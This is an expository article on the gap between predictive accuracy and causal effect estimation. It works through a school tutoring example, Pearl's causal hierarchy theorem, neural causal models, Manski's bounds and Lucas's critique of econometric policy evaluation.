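# Does accurate prediction give valid estimates of what an intervention would do?

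## Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

Machine learning builds models from data instead of hand-written rules, and most of its uses are predictive, such as identifying which borrowers will default or which pupils will fail. Causal inference is the part of statistics concerned with what an action does, such as how many more pupils would pass if their school gave them tutoring. The two tasks often use the same records and software. But a model that predicts outcomes very well can be badly wrong about the effect of an action, and can even make a helpful action look harmful. These errors have more to do with how the records came about than with the quality of the model.

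In this literature, a treatment is any action whose effect is in question, such as a drug, a price cut or an hour of tutoring, and a policy is a rule for who gets which treatment. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Description summarises data, for example by calculating the share of people in a health database who have diabetes. Prediction maps some features of the world to others, for example from a patient's measurements at admission to death within a week. Counterfactual prediction, which causal inference requires, estimates what would have happened under a different course of action, for example by comparing the death rate if a health service had screened everyone for colorectal cancer with the rate if it had screened nobody.

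### Fitting a predictor and scoring it

Most predictive models are built by a supervised learning algorithm, which uses records of past cases, each with some characteristics, X, and an outcome, Y. In a school, X might be a pupil's age, attendance and earlier marks, and Y whether the pupil passed. The algorithm searches a large family of functions for one whose output f(X) is close to Y on average. If closeness means small squared error, the best possible function is E[Y | X = x], the mean outcome among people with characteristics x. When the outcome is pass or fail, that mean is the share who pass.

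A flexible enough function can fit its training cases almost perfectly, including their chance features, so a close fit to those cases is little evidence that it will predict new ones well. The analyst therefore holds back some cases as a test set, fits the function to the rest, and compares its predictions for the test set with the actual outcomes. In cross-validation, a common refinement, the analyst repeats this with different portions held back and picks the degree of complexity with the lowest average error. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, notes that the procedure requires only that the cases are independent of one another and that X and Y are related in the test set as they were in the training set. The analyst doesn't need to know why they are related. Hernán and colleagues add that once people have chosen and measured the inputs and outputs, an algorithm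 can do the rest, and that the resulting model's accuracy in the population studied is not in question, however opaque the model is.

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's predictions match outcomes in new data that arose under the same conditions as the training data. A test set drawn from the same records as the training set reflects the same conditions, including how doctors chose patients for a drug or how teachers chose pupils for tutoring.

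### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

A treatment's effect on a person is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Only one of them can occur, and the other, which stays hypothetical, is called the counterfactual.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The year-end test yields one score, and nobody will ever see the score the same child would have got on the other programme. Holland pointed out that even flicking a light switch up and down and watching the lamp shows the switch's effect only if we assume that nothing else was turning the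 lamp on and off in the meantime. If the lamp had been flickering for no apparent reason, the experiment would be much weaker evidence. Laboratory scientists routinely make such assumptions. For pupils and patients, these assumptions are seldom believable, so researchers usually settle for an average effect over many people.

Two averages matter here:

- The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean effect over a whole population.
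- The conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the mean effect among people who share the characteristics x.

In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the conditional average effect to describe treatments that help some people more than others. This is still an average, and Holland warned that when effects vary widely from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to a particular individual, however carefully it is estimated.

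A test set cannot validate an effect estimate the way it validates a prediction. Each held-out case includes the Y that occurred, which is the right answer for a prediction, but no real test set contains Y(1) − Y(0), the right answer for an effect. In *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the standard way of evaluating machine learning does not apply, as there is no "true" treatment effect to validate against. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) explains that researchers can compute the error of an effect estimate directly only in benchmarks where they have simulated both potential outcomes. With real data, they must rely on quantities they can observe, such as the outcomes of the people a model ranks first for treatment. Athey observes that if the assumptions behind a causal estimate are false, the estimate may be off in the same way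 in both the training and test data, so agreement between the two does not show that it is right.

An average effect is easier to estimate than an individual one, but records show the mean of Y(1) only among people who got the treatment, and the average treatment effect depends on the mean of Y(1) over everybody. These two means can differ a good deal. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the mean outcome of the treated will be worse than the mean outcome if everyone took it. Holland called the difference in mean outcomes between treated and untreated people the prima facie effect, to distinguish it from the average treatment effect. A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so who gets it does not depend on how sick they are, and the two effects are equal apart from chance. Data collected without random assignment are called observational.

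The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses the same distinction in notation. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where we observe that X equals x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop. The shop can tell from its sales records that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, but it can't tell from those records alone what would happen if it doubled its price, because earlier price rises happened under particular market conditions.

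Athey illustrates the difference with a hotel chain that wants to estimate how full its competitors are from their online prices. A good model will correctly treat a high price as a sign of a full hotel, since hotels raise prices as they fill. But if the chain used that model to estimate how raising all its own prices by 5 percent would affect its occupancy, the model's predictions, taken at face value, would imply that more guests would come.

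### A worked example

A school has 1,000 pupils, half of them weak and half strong. Tutoring helps both groups but helps weak pupils more, so the teachers send most of the tutors to weak pupils.

| | Pupils | Pass rate without tutoring | Pass rate with tutoring | Pupils who get tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 500 | 40% | 60% | 400 (80%) |
| Strong | 500 | 80% | 90% | 100 (20%) |

The school records who had tutoring and who passed, but not how well prepared each pupil was beforehand. Of the 500 tutored pupils, 330 (66%) pass, of whom 240 are weak and 90 strong. Of the 500 untutored pupils, 360 (72%) pass, of whom 40 are weak and 320 strong. The best predictor built from these records gives a tutored pupil a 66% chance of passing and an untutored pupil a 72% chance. It will also be right, on average, about next year's pupils, as long as teachers keep choosing whom to tutor in the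 same way.

If every pupil had tutoring, 300 weak and 450 strong pupils would pass, or 75%. If none had it, 200 weak and 400 strong pupils would pass, or 60%. The average treatment effect is therefore +15 points. Treating the −6 point difference between tutored and untutored pupils as the effect would wrongly suggest that tutoring does harm. In Pearl's notation, P(pass | tutoring) is 66%, while P(pass | do(tutoring)) is 75%.

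The −6 is the sum of two differences, +18 and −24. Tutoring raised the pass rate of the pupils who got it by 18 points (most of them were weak, and weak pupils gain 20). Without tutoring, only 48% of those pupils would have passed, which is 24 points below the untutored group's rate.

No amount of testing on held-out pupils would reveal the mistake, because the wrong numbers score better on the test set. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the predictor that outputs 66% and 72% has a mean squared error of about 0.213, while one that outputs the causally correct 75% and 60% has an error of about 0.224. An analyst who selects models by accuracy would therefore reject the causally correct one. Athey describes the same general problem with prices and sales, where a model that captures the true effect of a price change will often fit a test set less well than a purely predictive one, and does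 better only when the firm actually changes its prices.

The predictions fail when the school changes who gets tutoring. If the head teacher cancels tutoring because of the −6, the predicted pass rate is 72% but the actual rate is 60%. If the head teacher pays for tutoring for all, the predicted rate is 66% but the actual rate is 75%. Even a lottery for the same 500 places would make the predictions wrong, because 75% of tutored pupils and 60% of the rest would pass, though neither the tutoring nor the pupils had changed. *From algorithms to action*, an article on prediction models in medicine, explains that such a model gives the chance of an outcome on the unspoken assumption that people will keep making treatment decisions as they did before.

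### Confounding, selection and transfer

The predictor in the school went wrong because of confounding, which is bias that arises when something influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. In the school, preparedness influenced both. Hernán and colleagues use the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Women who smoke while pregnant differ from those who do not in how much alcohol they drink, what they eat and whether they get proper prenatal care, all of which affect the baby's chance of survival. Simply comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of smoking with the effects of these other differences.

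If the school had recorded preparedness, an analyst could have compared similarly prepared pupils and recovered the 15 points. But putting every available variable into the model can mislead, as the smoking case shows. Birthweight strongly predicts infant death, so an algorithm designed for accuracy will use it. Yet among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, and a careless reader might conclude that smoking protects them. Hernán and colleagues say that analysts should not adjust for birthweight, because smoking lowers it. An analyst can't learn this from a table of associations, which doesn't show what causes what.

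Selection into the sample is a separate problem because it concerns who appears in the data, not who got the treatment. Suppose a school knows the results of only 700 of its 1,000 pupils, and 80% of those 700 passed. The overall pass rate is 0.7 × 80% plus 0.3 times the unknown rate among the other 300, so it could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) give the general form of this sum in *Statistics in the Age of AI* and stress that no method of filling in missing values can turn the unknown rate into an observed one. A larger dataset with the same gap would give a more precise estimate, but that estimate could still be wrong.

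External validity is the question of whether an effect found in one population or setting holds in another. A flawless trial in the school above would find an average gain of 15 points. In a school where 80% of pupils are weak, the same tutoring would add 18 points on average, and where only 20% are weak it would add 12, even though it helps each kind of pupil exactly as much as before. In practice, the tutors and the exam would differ as well.

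These difficulties come before any question of technique. They concern identification, which statisticians distinguish from estimation. An effect is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Estimation means computing that value, with some error, from a limited number of cases. Athey's test for identification is whether one could eventually learn the effect from an endless supply of the same kind of data. Sosa and Betancourt call a quantity identified if it has the same value in any two states of the world that would produce the same distribution of data.

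The tutoring records fail this test because a second school, where tutoring has a different effect, could produce identical records. In that school, all pupils are equally prepared, half of them get tutoring, and the tutoring is so bad that it lowers their chance of passing from 72% to 66%. The effect is +15 points in the first school and −6 in the second, and Sosa and Betancourt prove that no method that uses only the records can settle on the right answer in both. More pupils and better algorithms will make the estimates of 66% and 72% more precise, but they cannot show which school the records came from.

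### From a prediction to a decision

Stanford economist Susan Athey brought the problem to a wide scientific audience in February 2017 with an article in *Science*, "Beyond prediction: Using big data for policy problems". The article was part of a special section on the limits of prediction, which Jasny and Stone (2017) introduced in *Prediction and Its Limits*. Athey granted that prediction methods had been extremely productive in medicine and in deciding where cities should send fire and health inspectors. But she also identified "gaps between making a prediction and making a decision" (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Beyond prediction*), and argued that optimising decisions with data requires understanding the assumptions involved in going from one to the other.

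Customer retention was one of the cases. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, an account of the article for Stanford's business school, explains that a firm can use off-the-shelf software to predict which customers are likely to leave. But the firm's money is best spent on customers whom a discount or an email would persuade to stay, and finding them may require a randomised experiment. At one firm that did a more rigorous analysis, only 50% of the customers at high risk of leaving were also among those for whom the intervention worked best. In another case, hip replacement, a prediction can identify patients who will probably die soon of something else and should be spared the operation, but not which of the remaining patients would benefit most.

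Raji and colleagues state the choice as two rules. One gives the treatment to people whose expected outcome without it, E[Y(0) | X], is worst. The other gives it to people whose expected improvement, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is largest. In the tutoring example, both rules select the weak pupils, who are most likely to fail and also gain the most. If tutoring had added 5 points for weak pupils and 10 for strong ones, the first rule would still have selected the weak pupils, but the second would have selected the strong ones. Raji and colleagues do not regard the first rule as simply an error, since a society may want to help the worst-off first even if the average outcome is lower as a result. They object that organisations often make this choice without noticing, by adopting whatever prediction tool already exists.

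A decision maker can do worse with a perfectly calibrated forecast, meaning one that matches average outcomes, than with no forecast. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a person's outcome is a known characteristic plus the effect per unit of a treatment multiplied by its amount. For someone whose characteristic is 1, a model forecasts an outcome of 2, so past treatment must account for the other 1. If people got one unit of treatment on average, the effect per unit is +1 and treatment helps. A decision maker who wrongly believes that the average was −1 (amounts can be negative) will infer from the same forecast that the effect is −1, and will withhold a helpful treatment.

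A prediction can be enough to make a decision when the effect of the action is already known or easy to find out by trying. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because everyone already knows what umbrellas do. Raji and colleagues borrow this example from earlier work by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others. The hip patient with weeks to live is a similar case. Hernán and colleagues extend the point to the board game Go, where the rules fix the consequences of every move and a program can play any number of further games, which amounts to running experiments. With a chronic disease or a school system, the effect of an action is usually neither known in advance nor easy to find out by trying, so the decision needs causal evidence.

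Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each answers a different part of it. A mathematical proof can establish what no method could learn from a given sort of data, though not how large the errors are in practice. Researchers measure those errors most directly by comparing an observational estimate with a randomised trial of the same treatment. In simulations they know every true effect, but only for a world they made up. Field experiments can compare treating people at high risk with treating those likely to benefit, in one place at a time. Records from hospitals, courts and schools show what happened after institutions started using predictors, often without a clean comparison group. Studies of transfer test whether an effect holds for other people and places. Tests of language models and other large pretrained models can show how well they handle causal problems whose answers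 the testers already have. Those tests don't establish how far to trust the models on an effect that nobody has measured.

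## Mathematical results: what data alone cannot determine

The tutoring records could have come from either School A, the school in the worked example, or School B, where all pupils are equally prepared and tutoring does harm.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which pupils get tutors | Teachers, who favour weak pupils | A lottery |
| Pass rate of tutored pupils in the records | 66% | 66% |
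| Pass rate of untutored pupils in the records | 72% | 72% |
| Pass rate if everyone had tutoring | 75% | 66% |
| Pass rate if nobody had tutoring | 60% | 72% |
| Average effect of tutoring | +15 points | −6 points |

An algorithm that learns only from the records must give the same estimate for both schools. An estimate of +15 is correct for School A but 21 points too high for School B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is +4.5, which is off by 10.5 points in each school, however many pupils the records cover.

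A randomised trial would show how tutoring affects exam results. A table of tutoring and exam results would also be enough if the head teacher confirmed that a lottery had picked the pupils for tutoring, but the table itself doesn't contain that fact.

### Structural causal models

To say in general what records leave open, we need a way to describe the process that produces them. The usual one is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

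- background variables, U, which factors outside the model determine and which the analyst usually can't see;
- observed variables, V, such as tutoring and exam results;
- a function for each observed variable, which sets its value from some of the background variables and some of the other observed ones;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In School A, the background variables are a pupil's preparedness and two random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for all other influences. A weak pupil gets a tutor if the first number is below 0.8, and a strong pupil if it is below 0.2. A weak pupil with a tutor passes if the second number is below 0.6, and the pass rates for the other three groups serve as cutoffs in the same way. In School B, every pupil gets a tutor if the first number is below 0.5, and passes if the second is below 0.66 with a tutor or 0.72 without one.

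An intervention replaces one function in the model with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. To find out what would happen if everyone had tutoring, we replace the rule that assigns tutors with the constant "tutored" and run the model again. The pass rate is then 75% in School A and 66% in School B. Pearl's P(y | do(x)) is defined as the probability of y in the model modified this way. The calculation relies on the other functions staying the same. For example, the tutors must not get worse when there are twice as many pupils to teach.

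### Three layers of questions

Pearl sorts the questions such a model can answer into three layers. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in particular cases if someone had acted differently, given what did happen in those cases.

A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how observing a value differs from setting it. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is zero. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is zero stays at one in six.

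Bareinboim and colleagues also describe an imaginary drug that looks quite different at each of the three layers. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. All of them survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Of the other patients, none survive with the drug, and 30% survive without it. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and only resistant patients have high blood pressure.

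- Association: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not.
- Intervention: if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have survived with it.

The drug looks good in the records because the doctors gave it to people it helped, but on average it does harm. The doctors still chose well, since 44% of patients survive under their choices, more than would survive if everyone or no one received the drug.

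In his note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl explains that researchers can estimate interventional quantities from randomised trials or calculate them from a suitable causal model. Counterfactual quantities require knowledge of the functions that relate the model's variables, or at least some of their properties. For example, no trial can show directly whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

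### The causal hierarchy theorem

With a complete structural causal model, analysts could answer questions in all three layers, but they usually have data from one layer and want an answer from a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that matches the truth on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If the intervention layer collapsed to the association layer, any model that fitted the records perfectly would also predict the effect of every action correctly.

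Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the layers do not collapse for almost every structural causal model. Formally, the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line on a dartboard has zero area, so an infinitely sharp dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it, even though the line exists. Similarly, a structural causal model chosen at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one with a collapse.

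For the step from association to intervention, the proof shows that this collapse never happens, not just that it almost never does, because there is always a second model with the same records and different effects. Suppose first that some observed variables in the true model influence others. We can then build a rival model in which none of them does, and one hidden variable sets them all. In the tutoring example, the rival is School C, where the hidden variable sets each pupil's tutoring and result together: 33% of pupils get a tutor and pass, 17% get a tutor and fail, 36% go without and pass, and 14% go without and fail. These are exactly the records of Schools A and B, but in School C tutoring has no effect, and 69% of pupils pass whatever the school decides about tutoring.

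If instead nothing in the true model influences anything else, the rival model needs an influence that never shows in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of patients get a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated in the data. These data fit a model in which the treatment is useless and treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50%. They also fit a model in which the treatment would cure a certain kind of patient who never gets it, so treating everyone would raise the rate to 75%.

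A similar argument shows that the results of interventions do not generally determine counterfactuals. Suppose one tutored pupil would pass with or without tutoring and another would fail either way. If we swap their untutored results, tutoring now causes the first to pass and the second to fail. The overall pass rates with and without tutoring stay the same, so no trial would detect the swap. There are exceptions, such as a model in which the outcome always copies the treatment. A trial does settle every counterfactual in these models, but they make up the set of measure zero.

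The theorem covers models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It places no other restriction on the form of the functions. It shows that someone who wants to infer effects from records must, in general, add an assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues note that extra computing time, memory or data does not help an analyst who can express only lower-layer questions. They also warn against reading the theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible.

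Nature doesn't draw causal models at random, so a set of measure zero could still contain the cases that matter. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), by Ibeling and Icard, who also helped prove the original theorem, proves a version that does not depend on a choice of measure. It shows that collapse is confined to a "meager" set, which is topology's notion of a negligible one. The paper also proves that no quantity of trial results could verify any assumption strong enough to take an analyst from trial results to counterfactuals in general, even if the analyst knows the order in which the variables occur.

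However, Ibeling and Icard cite an earlier result that observational data are enough to recover the whole model if all the functions are linear, the random influences do not follow a bell curve, and no hidden factor affects two variables at once. Relying on this result requires grounds for believing all three conditions.

### What a neural network can express and what it can learn

A neural network trained on enough records will not necessarily reproduce the process behind them, even though a large enough network can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why. It defines a neural causal model, which is a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1, and proves two results about it.

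The first result is that for any structural causal model whose observed variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three layers. The second is a neural version of the hierarchy theorem: for almost every true model, a neural causal model can match the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions or counterfactuals.

These results are consistent. One setting of a network's weights reproduces School A, including the effects of interventions, and another reproduces School B. Training adjusts the weights to fit the records, and both settings fit them equally well. A larger network can represent more such settings, so increasing its size doesn't help identify the true one.

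Xia and colleagues therefore add a causal diagram to the data, showing which variables may directly influence which others and where hidden common causes may exist. They also devised a test of whether the diagram and the data together determine an effect. The analyst trains two networks that fit the data and are consistent with the diagram, one to make the effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If both give the same value, that value is correct, provided the diagram is correct. If the values differ, the diagram and data do not determine the effect. With unlimited data and perfect training, this test never misclassifies an effect. In practice, the analyst has to choose how small a gap between the two values to treat as zero.

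Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated data from eight diagrams. The effect is identified in only four of them. One of the other four, called the bow, has the same form as the tutoring problem, in which a treatment affects an outcome and something hidden may affect both.

Data can also fail to determine an effect even when there are no hidden causes, because some combinations of circumstances never occur in the data. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) study a learner that already knows which variables influence which in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They prove that the learner's worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. The same reasoning gives the 10.5 points above, which is half of 21. Once the data contain every combination that can occur naturally, more data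 of the same kind do not reduce this limit.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digits. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers altered one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, as often as labels based only on hue would have. Testing on the held-out pictures could not reveal this because shape and hue were correlated in them, as in the training pictures.

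### How far apart the possible answers are

The hierarchy theorem shows that records leave something undetermined, but not how much. The economist Charles Manski worked out the amount for a single effect around 1990. His bounds use only the records and the outcome's known minimum and maximum, which in the tutoring example are 0 for a fail and 1 for a pass.

Half the pupils had tutoring, and 66% of them passed, so they contribute 33 points to the pass rate that would result if everyone had tutoring. Nobody knows how the other half would have done with tutoring. They would add nothing if they all failed and 50 points if they all passed, so the rate lies between 33% and 83%. Similarly, the untutored half contributes 36 points to the pass rate that would result if nobody had tutoring, so that rate lies between 36% and 86%.

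The lowest possible average effect is 33 − 86 = −53 points, and the highest is 83 − 36 = +47 points. Schools A, B and C all lie inside this range. It is exactly 100 points wide, and a count of pupils shows why this doesn't depend on the particular numbers:

- Tutoring may have helped, at best, the 330 tutored pupils who passed and the 140 untutored pupils who failed. That is 470 of the 1,000 pupils, or +47 points.
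- It may have harmed (or would have harmed), at worst, the 170 tutored pupils who failed and the 360 untutored pupils who passed. That is 530 pupils, or −53 points.

Every pupil belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the two limits are always 100 points apart. Neither group can have fewer than zero members, so the interval always includes zero. Therefore, when the outcome is pass or fail, records without assumptions can never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average. They can only rule out extreme effects, such as a gain of 60 points in this school.

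More data make estimates of the bounds on an effect more precise but do not bring the bounds closer together. The online tutorial *Introduction to Partial Identification* uses simulated data in which the true effect is 27 points and a simple comparison of treated and untreated cases gives 38. Manski's bounds run from −30 to +70, and they are as wide with 5,000 cases as with 100. Adding one restriction narrows the interval by about a third, to between −23 and +45, so the effect could still be positive or negative.

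Assumptions can narrow the range much further. If we assume that tutoring never causes a pupil to fail who would otherwise have passed, the range in the school shrinks to between 0 and +47 points. This rules out School B, but only by assuming that schools like it don't exist. If we instead assume that tutored and untutored pupils were alike to begin with, the range shrinks to a single value, −6. That assumption, a simple case of what statisticians call unconfoundedness, is true in School B and false in School A. An analyst can also relax this assumption by allowing for a limited amount of hidden selection, and report how the range widens as the limit rises.

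### Whether causal inference needs its own formalism

Pearl has long argued that the language of statistics cannot express causal questions without an addition, the do-operator. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review of Pearl's book, the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. He did agree with the book that causal diagrams deal with the direction of influences and statistics with their size.

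In *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) go further and argue that ordinary probability can answer any causal question if the modeller writes down a joint distribution over every situation of interest, including the one in which someone intervenes. On this view, the do-operator is a convenient but optional shorthand.

The main example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it and also have longer headaches, so in survey data headache length can rise with the dose even when aspirin helps. The modeller writes down one set of variables (severity, dose and duration) for the people surveyed, and a second set for an imagined world in which someone else decides the dose. The model assumes that severity has the same distribution in both worlds, that the dose in the imagined world does not depend on severity, and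 that duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both. The usual rules of probability then give the expected duration for any dose t. In this model it is proportional to t^(−c), where c is the strength of aspirin's effect, so a larger dose shortens the headache if c is positive.

This calculation correctly derives an effect from survey data without causal notation, but the tutoring records suggest that it does not contradict the hierarchy theorem. One modeller could assume that the pass rates of tutored and untutored pupils would each stay the same if the school assigned tutors at random. The answer would be −6. Another could assume instead that the pass rates of weak and strong pupils, with and without tutoring, would stay the same, and take those unrecorded rates from School A. The answer would be +15. Both modellers have specified a valid joint distribution, and both distributions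 give the actual records the same probability. Probability theory can be used to derive each answer from its assumptions, but not to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that, without further assumptions, the observed data do not determine the effects of an intervention, and that nothing in a distribution shows how it would change if conditions changed. The theorem concerns only what follows from the distribution of the observed world. Their method starts from a joint distribution over two worlds, which already includes the modeller's assumption about how they are linked. The modeller still needs that assumption, but states it in the joint distribution instead of a causal diagram. They think their disagreement with Pearl is mainly about the word "statistical", which Pearl uses for methods that describe only the observed distribution and many statisticians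 use more broadly.

They add that someone using Bayesian methods, which update prior probabilities with data, can still calculate with an effect that is not identified. That is true, but the data may then contribute very little. Someone who starts by thinking Schools A and B are equally likely will still think so after a million records, because each record is equally probable in both schools.

Researchers who prefer different formalisms agree that causal inference requires assumptions as well as data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare three frameworks in *Causal Inference* and describe the subject as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Bareinboim (2025) treats the question, the data and the assumptions about the underlying model as three separate inputs, which all help determine whether the question can be answered.

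The choice of formalism still matters in practice because it affects how easily people notice their assumptions. Consider three yes-or-no variables in a chain, X, Z and Y, where each copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. The same data could come from a chain running from X to Y or from Y to X. An ordinary Bayesian network records only which variables are independent of which, so the direction makes no difference. But setting X to "yes" gives Y an 82% chance of being "yes" in the first chain and leaves that chance at 50% in the second. In a diagram whose arrows stand for causes, the analyst has to pick a direction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer to write out both the observed world and the world under intervention, which requires the modeller to state each link between them.

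A modeller who writes out both worlds can still choose the wrong links. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of a survey that, after people have taken aspirin, also measures their prostaglandins, the substances in the body through which the drug relieves pain. If the modeller treated prostaglandins like the initial severity of the headache, and assumed that the dose would not affect them in the imagined world, the model would leave out the main way aspirin works. The modeller could then conclude that aspirin does very little.

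## Mathematical results: what happens when a policy acts on the prediction

A structural causal model gives the right effect of a policy only if the policy leaves the model's other functions unchanged. For example, if pupils studied less at home once they all had tutors, even an analyst who knew every function would get the wrong answer. Economists have worried about this since the 1940s. More recently, computer scientists have studied the case where the policy is to use a prediction model.

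### From Haavelmo to Lucas

In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo distinguished between defining a causal parameter and estimating it from data. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* explains that he defined such parameters using hypothetical models in which some inputs vary while the others stay fixed.

Haavelmo applied the idea to household spending. Consumption depends on income, but income also depends on consumption, because one person's spending is another's earnings. Suppose households spend 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and national income is the sum of consumption and investment. If investment never varied, income and consumption would always rise and fall by the same amount, so a line fitted to the records would have a slope of 1 and would predict consumption from income perfectly. But if the government used taxes and public spending to raise income by a dollar, households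 would consume only 60 cents more. The fitted line depended on the relationship that previously determined income, and the government's policy replaces it.

Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 what a decision maker needs to know, using the example of a monopolist that pays a tax on its product. While the tax stays the same, the firm can find its most profitable output from its records of output and profit. If the tax is about to change for the first time, the old relationship between output and profit will no longer hold, and to work out the new one the firm must also know how the tax affects its profits.

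In both examples, people keep behaving by the same rules after the policy changes. Robert Lucas challenged that assumption in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 essay that made the problem famous among economists. At the time, economists used large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to national statistics, to forecast the economy and simulate policies. The forecasts were good over short periods, but Lucas argued that the features that made them good had nothing to do with evaluating policies. Households and firms decide how much to spend and invest partly based on what they expect to happen, including what the government will do. If the government starts to behave differently, they have reason to change their own rules, and the equations that described their behaviour change too.

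Lucas also thought that forecasters' own practices showed that the relationships were not stable. They mostly ignored data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and lowered a forecast if recent ones had been too high. These practices help keep forecasts accurate as the relationships drift, but policy simulations assumed that the relationships would stay fixed.

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

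One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects with a model that implicitly treated every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to stimulate a weak economy makes the credit temporary, so that firms buy equipment sooner.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14% a year and assumed that equipment loses 15% of its value each year. With no credit now or later, buying the machine and using it for a year costs $29, which is the $100 price plus $14 for capital, minus the $85 that the machine is still worth.

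With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90, which comes to $102.60 with the cost of capital. But the used machine is then worth $76.50, because anyone can buy a new one at 10% off. The year's use costs $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit will end next year, the firm still pays $102.60, but the used machine will be worth $85, so the year's use costs $17.60.

Expectations also matter in years without a credit. A firm that is sure of a credit next year knows that a machine bought today at full price will be worth only $76.50 by then. Using the machine for the year would cost $37.50, so the firm has a good reason to wait.

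| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use without the credit | Cost with the credit | Fall in cost when the credit starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit beforehand, then a permanent one | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| A credit for one year after about five years without | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| A credit every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. The same 10% credit therefore has about 4.5 times as much effect in the second case as in the first, and about 7 times as much in the third. An economist who had seen only permanent credits could measure their effect exactly and still badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one. Lucas noted that the factor of 4.5 would probably be smaller if firms took more than a year to adjust, but he still thought the credit's potential stimulus could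 well be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied.

Lucas applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the relative price of its own product. Data from a period of steady average inflation show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government permanently raises inflation to exploit the trade-off, firms come to expect the higher rate, and output returns to its usual path.

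### Policy-invariant relationships and the size of the shift

Economists call a relationship structural, or policy-invariant, if it stays the same under all the policies they want to compare. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces both terms to economists associated with the Cowles Commission, a research group in mathematical economics. In the tax example, the cost of capital, the rate of depreciation and the demand for firms' products are policy-invariant by assumption. The response of investment to the credit is not policy-invariant, but it would be if every credit were permanent.

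An analyst who knows the policy-invariant parts can work out how people would respond to a rule that no government has tried, as in the table. This works only if people know the rule too. Lucas thought that economists could hope to predict responses to a well-understood change of rule, but not to a series of unannounced decisions.

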